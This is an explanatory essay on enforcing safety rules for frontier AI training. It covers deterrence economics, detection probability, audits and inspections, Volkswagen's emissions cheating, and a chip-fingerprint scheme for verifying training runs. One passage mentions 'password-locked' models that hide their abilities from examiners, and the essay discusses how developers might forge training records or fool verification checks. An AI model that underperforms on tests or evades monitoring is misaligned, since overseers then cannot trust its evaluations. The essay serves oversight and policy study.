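# Enforcing safety rules on frontier AI training: why penalties depend on detecting violations

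## Why a penalty works only if violations are found

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. A company, called the developer, builds the model in a training run, during which software feeds it text and other data and keeps adjusting its parameters. These parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips worked together for weeks or months, and runs have grown since.

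Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Some laws place duties on a developer only above a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months. So a run of this size takes a data centre and a lot of money. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conceded in *Frontier AI Regulation* that compute is a crude stand-in for danger, since better data or better algorithms can produce a strong model with less of it. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows the figure roughly before the run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

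A mandatory safety measure for training governs how the developer conducts the run, rather than what it later sells. A law might require tests for dangerous capabilities at set points during the run. Developers commonly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, to see how training is going. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might require a risk assessment at that stage, because a dangerous ability can emerge months before the run ends. A law might also require developers to protect the model's weights. A finished model is in effect one very large file, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, puts a thief who copies that file in the same position as someone who paid for the training. Other rules might require developers to carry out risky tests in a secure environment, cut off from outside networks, or to tell the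 government about planned runs and about things that go wrong.

The wording of such duties affects how easy they are to enforce. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrasted a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with a rule that prescribes a particular test protocol. An inspector can check whether the developer followed the protocol. Experts can disagree about whether a system was "safe", and developers employ many of those experts. Schuett and colleagues nevertheless recommended starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, because the risks are poorly understood and detailed rules become outdated. They accepted that principles cost more to enforce.

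### The arithmetic of deterrence

The usual way of thinking about penalties comes from economics. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the decision to break a law as an ordinary choice under risk. Let Y be the offender's income including the proceeds of the offence, F the penalty in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value the offender places on each level of income. The expected value of offending is then

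p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For a risk-neutral firm that cares only about money, U is the amount of money, and the expression becomes Y − pF. If g is the gain from violating, the firm complies when the expected penalty, pF, exceeds g. The break-even detection probability is therefore g/F. If p is zero, the expected penalty is zero, however large F is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a required test partway through training would cost a developer $20 million in staff time, chips and delay. If the penalty for skipping it is $1 million, the developer comes out $19 million ahead even when the authority catches every violation. If the penalty is instead 3% of annual revenue, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would face a penalty of $1.5 billion. That is enough to deter it once p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 1.3%. The authority could therefore deter this developer by catching one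 violation in fifty, but not by catching one in a hundred.

| Gain from violating | Penalty | Detection probability above which the penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | None: too small even at 100% |
| $20 million | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | None: too small even at 100% |

A threshold of 1.3% may be easy to meet, but it applies only when a violation saves just the price of a test. If the test would also have delayed a release by a month, and a month's lead over competitors is worth 500 million dollars, the authority has to catch one violation in three. Shavit and *Certified Safe* both warn of this kind of race, in which each developer cuts corners because it expects its rivals to. Revenue is also an awkward base for a fine. A start-up with rich investors and 100 million dollars in revenue would face a penalty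 of 3 million, so it would save money by skipping the 20-million-dollar test even if it were certain to be caught.

### What the authority has to learn

Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, so suspicion alone does not count. To punish a breach of a training rule, an authority has to learn that a covered run took place, what the developer did in it and who was responsible, and have enough proof for a court. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authority has a 90% chance of knowing about a given run, a 10% chance of then finding out that the developer skipped the test, a 90% chance of tying the run to the right company and a 50% chance of proving all this. Multiplying these chances gives a p of about 4%. Knowing about every run would raise p only to 4.5%, while doubling the chance of learning what happened inside the run would raise it to about 8%.

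When a product is on sale, an authority can easily get most of what it needs to find and prove a violation. Anyone can buy a toaster, take it apart and test it. Customers who get hurt complain, the maker's name is on the box, and the toaster itself can serve as evidence in court. A training run has no customers, and the object an outsider would need to examine is on the developer's own machines.

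The existence of a training run is the hardest of the four to hide. Shavit noted that large-scale training leaves a large physical and logistical footprint, and *Certified Safe* rated secret training as a minor problem because only a few data centres could host it. That rating was a little optimistic, partly because it relied on a reporting duty in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer might also rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. To address this, *Certified Safe* proposes requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

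It is much harder to see what the developer did in the run. According to Shavit, there is no easily observable difference between training a model for a beneficial purpose and training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and at most the code and data differ. If the developer skips a test, there is even less evidence, since the finished model may be identical to one that was tested. Test results may also be false. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the input contains a password, so an examiner could test the right model and still underestimate what it can do.

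The lack of outside evidence also makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a violation and to prove that it happened. One company may own the chips, another may rent them and a third may supply the data, and once a model exists, somebody can copy its weights without leaving a trace. The evidence of what happened is in the developer's own logs and messages. If the law requires only "reasonable" precautions, even a prosecutor with complete logs still has to show that the developer's precautions were unreasonable.

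Even for ordinary crime, p can be low. In Becker's figures for seven major felonies in the United States in 1960, about 15% of the offences known to the police led to a guilty finding. Nobody can count all the tests skipped inside a company, so an authority that has found no violations cannot easily tell whether developers are obeying the rule or whether it is looking in the wrong place.

### Huge fines for the few who get caught

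If only the product pF matters, a government could let p fall and raise F to compensate, as Becker himself argued. Police, judges and inspectors cost money, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains the underlying reasoning, which is that crime and fighting crime are both costly and the best policy minimises the total. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy in Becker's model is to set p arbitrarily close to zero and F high enough to make up for it. In the invented example, a fine of 200 billion dollars would deter the 20-million-dollar violation if the chance of detection were above one in 10,000.

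A developer with 50 billion in revenue probably cannot pay 200 billion. A firm can lose no more than it has, so the penalty it considers is the smaller of F and its total assets A. With assets of 30 billion, the break-even probability cannot fall below 20 million divided by 30 billion, or about 0.07%, however large the statutory penalty is. Once F exceeds A, only a higher p adds deterrence.

Managers also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ a good deal from the true risk. If the authority has never caught anyone, a manager has little reason to distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of being caught from no chance, and may have changed jobs before any case is brought.

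High penalties can also seem disproportionate. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, in which case raising F lowers p, and a larger F no longer reliably makes up for a smaller p. He cited English criminal law of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which prescribed death for many lesser crimes, though the courts seldom imposed it. He also noted that society might dislike the inequality of ruining one offender while thousands of others go free. A government would probably hesitate to bankrupt one of a handful of frontier developers over a missed test, particularly if its own agencies used that developer's models, and the developer would know this.

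Becker's recommendation of a very low p holds only under particular assumptions. In the fuller version of his model, the best values of both p and F rise with the harm an offence does. Few people who worry about frontier models would expect the harm from violations to be small.

The view in criminology that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity goes back to the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria. Becker quoted a British judge, Lord Shawness, who said in 1965 that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". He also cited statistical studies by Smigel in 1965 and Ehrlich in 1967, which compared rates of seven felonies across American states. States with higher probabilities of conviction or heavier punishments tended to have less crime, and the probability usually had the larger effect. In Becker's theory, that pattern means offenders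 like risk.

These findings may apply only weakly to AI developers. The studies are about sixty years old, they concern burglary and car theft, and comparisons between states can mislead when the states differ in other ways. A company whose shareholders are indifferent to risk should respond equally to a 10% rise in p and a 10% rise in F. For companies, the stronger argument for certainty is that a company's limited assets cap F but not p. Field experiments on company inspections, covered in the next section, are also better evidence than the crime statistics.

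### Lawsuits after the harm, and good behaviour without penalties

The authority might not need to inspect training if the victims of a disaster could sue afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

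The main difficulty here is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with 10 billion dollars in assets has a model that carries a one-in-1,000 risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, but the developer's expected payment is at most 10 million because it can't pay more than its assets. A precaution that costs 50 million and halves the risk is worth 500 million to society but only 5 million to the developer, which will therefore skip it. The developer has even less reason to take precautions if it might escape being sued. For example, if someone uses a model's advice to build a weapon, investigators may never connect the weapon with the model.

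Liability has an advantage over regulation, though, because a developer understands its own model better than any regulator does. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to act on that knowledge without waiting for an official to write the right rule. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither method is necessarily better. Because regulators lack perfect information and firms escape some of their liability, society generally does best to use both. For catastrophic risks from training, liability is therefore a useful supplement to rules that apply before harm occurs, but a poor substitute for them.

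A different objection is that people obey many laws that nobody enforces. Becker's model has room for this, since he let the number of offences depend on other influences besides p and F, including a general disposition to obey the law. One can write it into the inequality. A firm complies if

pF + qR + N > g,

where R is the damage to its reputation if the public learns of the violation, q is the chance of that happening, and N is whatever its managers would sacrifice to avoid doing something they think wrong. With p at zero, a developer whose staff care enough about safety still runs the 20-million-dollar test. Shavit assumed as much when he wrote that law-abiding companies would comply, and that the danger lay with criminal or negligent ones and with rival governments.

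This limits the argument more for some measures than for others. A developer loses a great deal if a competitor steals its weights, so it already has strong reasons to protect them, and the law has to supply only the remaining incentive. It has less reason of its own to run a test that may delay a profitable release. Reputation does not remove the need for detection, because qR also depends on somebody finding out. Only N works when a violation stays completely secret, and a legislature cannot reliably know how large N is at a given company or whether it will survive a year of hard competition.

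### Making less detection go further

A government can encourage violators to report themselves by offering a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to a model like Becker's. If the penalty is again 1.5 billion dollars and p is 2%, a developer that breaks the rule expects to lose 30 million. If the law lets it pay 29 million when it comes forward, it does better to confess. Deterrence hardly suffers, since breaking the rule still costs 29 million against a gain of 20 million. Kaplow and Shavell found that the authority benefits because it doesn't have to find those who confess, and that those who confess benefit because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. With AI, a more important benefit may be that the authority learns about a dangerous model in time to act.

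However, the discounted fine has to fall as p falls. If p drops to 0.1%, a violator expects to lose only 1.5 million, so nobody will confess and pay 29 million. The authority could cut the discounted fine to 1.5 million, but that would not deter anyone from taking a gain of 20 million. Self-reporting makes existing detection more effective, but without any detection, a firm that cares only about money has no reason to come forward.

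Another approach is to punish obstruction. When a developer turns an inspector away or cannot produce a log required by law, the authority knows at once and needs little further proof. Financial regulators already rely on duties to keep records of transactions. Under a similar duty for AI training, a developer that skipped a test could no longer escape a penalty for lack of evidence, because failing to have the required record would itself be an offence.

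The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be of the same order as the loss the developer expects from the inspection, unless the authority can respond to a refusal in some other way, such as ordering the developer to stop the run. Suppose that the developer skipped the test and that an inspection has an even chance of establishing this. Letting the inspector in then costs the developer 750 million dollars in expectation. If refusal costs only 10 million, the developer will refuse and pay the penalty.

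Prior approval goes further by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. Under an ordinary rule, a developer may carry on until the authority demonstrates a breach, whereas an approval rule bars it from training or releasing a model until it has produced evidence of safety. American drug law made this change in 1938. The year before, as *Certified Safe* recounts, a company had sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and Congress then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

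*Certified Safe* describes an equivalent for AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A developer planning a run above a compute threshold would first apply for authorisation to train, giving details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities would progress, and security measures that the regulator could verify. During the run, the regulator would monitor training and list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each of them. After the run, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The scheme is appealing because the developer knows far more than the regulator and could not release the model until it had shared the relevant part of that knowledge.

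Regulators still have to detect violations under an approval system, but some of the burden shifts from establishing what happened inside a run to the easier question of whether an unapproved run exists. *Certified Safe* could not say how well a regulator would catch faked test results, or safety measures that a developer quietly dropped after approval. It also classed secret internal use as a serious unsolved problem, because a company might copy the model as soon as the supervised run ended and have its own engineers use it. Deception is a risk in aviation certification too. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars over a charge of fraud connected with the certification of the 737 MAX.

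There is some reason to expect AI developers to behave better under an approval system than Boeing did. Frontier models go out of date within a year or so, so a developer would soon need another approval and would suffer if the regulator no longer trusted it. *Certified Safe* suggested that Boeing was more willing to risk losing its regulator's trust because an aircraft maker needs new designs approved less often.

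### The white paper of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed many of these enforcement tools in July 2023, before that autumn's US executive order and the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Their white paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and think-tank researchers, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper argued that voluntary standards would probably be insufficient for frontier models, and called for government to set safety standards, gain visibility into developers' activities, and enforce compliance.

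The white paper proposed a supervisory authority that could publish the names of offenders, impose fines and, in egregious cases, shut a company out of the market. It stated that enforcement depends on detection: "All administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information." The authority might therefore need powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits, and developers might have to report serious accidents without being asked. The white paper also called for legal protection for employees who disclosed safety problems to the government.

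They also discussed requiring licences to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. The case for a development licence was that waiting until release could be too late, because before release thieves can steal a model and companies often use it internally. They cited as precedents the special certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft, and the federal programme that requires laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register and submit to inspections.

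The white paper hedged these proposals heavily. It said that licensing might burden developers of 2023's models out of proportion to the risk, and would make sense only if models came to threaten public safety on a large scale. It warned that regulation could entrench the largest companies and that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology. It also said that a regulator without enough expert staff would be open to capture by the industry, and that existing American schemes for bringing technologists into government probably would not supply enough of them.

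## Evidence from car emissions, factory pollution and workplace safety

Laws on AI training are too recent for anyone to measure how developers respond to the chance of being caught. Regulation of cars, factories and workplaces has a longer record, and in a few cases researchers could see how companies behaved when that chance changed. The Volkswagen case concerns a single company, but court documents describe it in unusual detail. The other evidence comes from India and California, where firms were selected at random for closer scrutiny, so researchers could compare them with similar firms that were not selected.

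### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets emissions limits. To get the certificate, the manufacturer runs the car through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, which works like a treadmill. In 2004 the United States began phasing in a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in diesel exhaust. Manufacturers had to comply fully by model year 2007.

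According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors at the company realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limit and also attracted enough American buyers. Their engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official test's sequence of speeds and ran the car in a mode that met the limit. On the road, the software switched to a mode that weakened the emissions controls, and the car sometimes released 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine. Their cars used less exhaust-cleaning liquid outside tests, so that they could have a smaller tank and more luggage space.

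American law calls such software a defeat device. Manufacturers had to list and justify every feature that adjusted the emissions controls in response to conditions such as speed and temperature, and Volkswagen did not list this software. The EPA relied on a test whose details every manufacturer knew and on lists that the manufacturers wrote themselves.

Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software that cheated the emissions test. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's original version was purely a way to beat the test and must not go into the American cars. Other engineers objected that autumn, and a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail, apparently because some cars were staying in test mode on the road. Engineers used a document to explain this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy it.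 The engineers then made the software better at detecting a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen later installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators that it was an improvement.

The tests that exposed this cheating had another purpose. According to CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's centre for research on engines and emissions, the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European legislators that low-emission diesel cars were feasible, so it commissioned the centre to test cars sold in America, where the limits were strict.

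Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third, from a different manufacturer, stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two worst cars passed the official test in the state's laboratory, emitting roughly half the limit or less. The researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests, so cold engines could not explain the gap.

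These measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions covered only the three cars. The readings also did not prove a violation by themselves because, as Carder told West Virginia University (2017), the United States had no standard for testing the emissions of such cars in use.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. In April, an internal presentation listed the fines per vehicle the company could face if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate. California's Air Resources Board and the EPA asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests, and Volkswagen responded with supposed technical explanations and repairs. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted to the California regulator what they had done. Volkswagen had been selling the cars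 since model year 2009.

The software was in about 590,000 cars. The law firm Osler noted that the government's 2016 lawsuit sought civil penalties of up to $37,500 per vehicle, for a theoretical total of more than $19 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion. Earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion addressed the cars on the road and the environmental damage. Together, the penalty and settlements total about $20 billion, or $34,000 a car, though most of that was not a fine.

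The prospect of such large losses may have failed to deter Volkswagen because its managers thought they were unlikely to be caught. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software was worth $2,000 a car, or $1.2 billion in all. Under the expected-penalty model, even a $20 billion loss would deter the company only if it put the chance of being caught above 6%. A manager in 2006 who knew that the official test took place in a laboratory might well have put the chance lower. But nobody outside the company knows what its managers believed, and they probably did not foresee how much it would pay. The incentives had changed by 2014, because the cars were already on the road. Owning up would have exposed the company to the fines, while hiding the software offered some chance of avoiding them.

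Large penalties may still deter some manufacturers. Volkswagen is famous because it got caught, but nobody can count the manufacturers that considered cheating and decided against it. The emissions limit also influenced Volkswagen, whose engineers made sure that its cars met the limit in the laboratory, where regulators measured emissions.

Regulators responded to Volkswagen's violations by changing what they measured. The EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced within a week that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The 2017 settlement required Volkswagen to road-test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the violations.

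### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

The West Virginia researchers could test a Volkswagen without Volkswagen's permission. A factory is harder to examine, and many regulators rely on private auditors to do it. In 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The penalties looked severe, since the authorities could cut off water and electricity to a plant that filed no audit, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certification.

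Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's Pollution Control Board to test a new auditing system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of the 233 plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more.

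Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements. To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues had the colleges re-measure a sample of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for fine particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

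The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued. At plants in the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). On one measure of water pollution, plants that released their waste water without further treatment had an average reading of 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a limit of 30. For them, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams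 per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average plant at about five times the limit. This may partly explain why the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The Board's records suggest this was because an honest report put those plants at much greater risk of severe penalties. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% above the limit, the Board threatened to close it or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases.

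The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They gave good reasons to think the high readings were real, including the plants' previous violations. They also could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checking, because they introduced all three together. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began a year later. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually have colluded with the people checking them.

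Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### More inspections, but little less pollution

Alongside the audit reform, Duflo and colleagues tested the simpler idea of sending inspectors more often. Working with the Board, they raised the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra inspections revealed more violations, but emissions changed little.

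Detection deterred violations only where a plant expected a serious penalty to follow. The Board often imposed heavy sanctions on extreme violators, but most of the additional inspections went to other plants. For a plant at 1.4 times the limit, doubling the number of inspections might double its chance of being caught, but if the usual consequence is a letter, the expected penalty is still close to zero and the plant has no reason to buy a new filter.

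The Board had also been targeting its ordinary inspections at the plants it expected to be dirtiest. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. The researchers used the experiment to build a model of how the Board and the plants behave. In simulations with that model, inspections the Board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model being right, whereas the weak effect of the additional inspections was measured in the experiment.

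The results of the two Gujarat experiments are somewhat hard to reconcile. If the dirtiest plants already received up to ten inspections a year, it is not obvious why more honest audits led them to pollute less. The most likely explanation is that the Board did not know which plants were dirtiest. The 2018 paper describes the Board's information on pollution as poor and predicts that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An accurate audit could expose a plant that the Board had wrongly thought was fairly clean.

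### Safety inspections in California

Random inspections did better in California. The effect of workplace inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where there has been an accident or a complaint. Injuries at such a workplace will often fall afterwards even if the inspector does nothing, because the previous year was unusually bad. California's workplace safety agency also inspects some workplaces at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

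Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and spent 26% less on compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' ability to stay in business. With 409 pairs, they could have missed a small effect on jobs, but probably not severe financial harm to employers.

Total injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average cost per injury fell by about a fifth. This suggests that inspections prevented serious injuries as well as minor ones. If employers had reduced the figures by discouraging workers from reporting minor injuries, the number of injuries should have fallen by a larger percentage than their total cost. However, a few very expensive injuries can distort the average, so this is only weak evidence.

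The comparison probably understates the overall effect of inspections. The uninspected workplaces knew they might be next, so any precautions they took in response don't show up as a difference between the groups. The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fear of penalties, since an inspector who points out that a saw has no guard is giving useful advice even if there is no fine.

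Inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat because employers gain more from preventing injuries than factories gain from cutting pollution. Employers pay for injuries through higher insurance costs and lost working time, so preventing them saves money. A textile factory that cleans its waste water pays the whole cost, while people downstream get most of the benefit.

### Applying these results to AI developers

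Whether inspections alone would change what AI developers do may depend on what the inspector checks. Developers already want to keep their models' weights secure, so an inspector who finds a weakness helps them, much as in California. A test that could delay a release is more like cleaning waste water, and finding more violations would probably change little unless developers expected a heavy penalty.

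Nobody could run the Gujarat experiment on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. If a regulator inspected three companies closely and left three alone, a change of management at one company could easily outweigh the effect of the inspections. The companies also differ so much that one developer's figures are a poor guide to what another's should be. But a small industry is easier to cover. Gujarat's Board had about 20,000 plants to watch and had to guess which were worst. An AI regulator with enough skilled staff could visit every frontier developer several times a year.

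A more serious difficulty is that most of what happens in a training run happens once, whereas emissions from factories and cars can be measured again. Factories pollute continually, so the engineering colleges could check an auditor's reading ten days later. The West Virginia researchers could test cars that had left the factory long before. Saved checkpoints are a partial exception, since a second team could repeat a safety test on the same partly trained model. The law would have to require developers to keep the checkpoints, and the team would need a way to confirm that it had received the right one. Even then, the team could not check whether a secure test environment had been cut off from outside networks three months earlier.

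The studies also relied on standards that anyone could apply. Duflo and colleagues could count false reports because the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They could not have done this with a duty to take "reasonable" precautions. AI developers' methods are changing so fast that an equally precise rule might soon be outdated. Developers might also learn to recognise a precise public test, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Regulators could make cheating harder by varying their tests without warning, but a developer might then argue that it had never agreed to meet that standard. The same problem arose with Volkswagen's readings on the road, which were alarming but not subject to any limit. Regulators could act only once they had found the illegal software that caused the high readings.

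The lesson about who pays the auditor is easier to apply to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits suffer from the same conflict of interest, and AI auditors would have the same reason to keep their clients happy. Some details would have to change. Random assignment would do little if only three firms were able to audit a frontier developer, and it would be wasteful to replace an auditor who had just spent months learning the company's systems. The researchers suggest assignments of more than one year for complicated clients. Payment from a central fund and surprise checks on the auditor's work would still be possible, even in a very small market.

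Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than it did for cars. Volkswagen confessed about seven years after it first sold the cars, and regulators took more than a year of that time even after researchers had shown them where to look. Many of the earliest cars were still on the road in 2015, so the company could repair them or buy them back. Seven years after a skipped test, a frontier model would be several generations out of date, and any harm the test might have prevented would already have happened.

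## Monitoring chips to check training runs

A finished training run leaves little for an outsider to test, so in 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that the chips store evidence during training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was helping to train, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for the fingerprint.

The idea comes from nuclear inspections. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how countries use theirs. The proposal covers both governments checking companies on their own territory and countries checking each other. Checking another country is much harder, because a government that wants to cheat can employ skilled hackers and order its companies to help. A domestic safety law could probably rely on a weaker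 version.

### Fingerprints, records and inspections

A frontier model is too big to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, and the slice changes with every training step. Under the proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would pause the chip at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copy the slice to the developer's storage. It would also compute a hash of the slice, a short code that no other data would in practice produce. The chip would keep this hash where the developer could not alter it. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.

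An inspector can't learn anything about the model from the hash alone, but the developer must later produce a slice that matches it and show how training arrived at that slice. To do this, the developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript: the data in the order the model received them, the code and settings, the random starting point, and a series of checkpoints. Anyone who repeated the training from a true transcript would end up with almost the same weights.

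Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, redo the training between them, and see whether the result was close to the second checkpoint. They couldn't expect an exact match, because chips introduce tiny random errors. Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised this kind of check in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning, to help developers prove that a model was their own work.

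To collect the fingerprints, inspectors would choose chips at random from a developer's stock. They would check each serial number, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering with the firmware or the casing. They could do this in the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site. Shavit would count a developer's refusal to allow the inspection as a sign of guilt.

Random sampling works only if inspectors know about every chip, so the last part of the scheme is a register of owners. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Governments could count the chips as they left these factories and record each later sale. Inspections would also check the register, because an owner that had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

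Once inspectors have a transcript they trust, they can use it to check rules about:

- the total training compute
- the training data, such as whether they include code for breaking into computers
- the training settings, such as the share of training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks
- the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities
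- combinations of these, such as a maximum test score for any model trained heavily to write code.

A government could use such facts to enforce a duty to report large runs, a ban on certain runs, a requirement for approval, or a requirement to give a model further safety training.

All this depends on inspectors being able to spot a forged transcript, and in 2023 nobody knew how to do that reliably. Researchers had already found ways to fool proof-of-learning. A developer hiding a violation would also be a more dangerous forger than the method was designed for, since it would know the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it had spent on training. Shavit suggested requiring developers to start every run from a verifiable random seed, so that they could not pass off one long run as several short ones, and to log a hash of their data and settings before training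 began. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Logging the data in advance is awkward with reinforcement learning because the model generates much of it during training. This problem has become more serious since 2023 because developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an illegal run. The number they have to inspect in each monitoring period is

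s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))·(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

where

- s is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the training compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the developer owns
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip stores per day
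- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

In the formula, H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip stored at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period. Multiplying these two chances gives the chance that a single inspection turns up evidence. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss the run to 1 − p, and Tm/T spreads those inspections over the length of the run.

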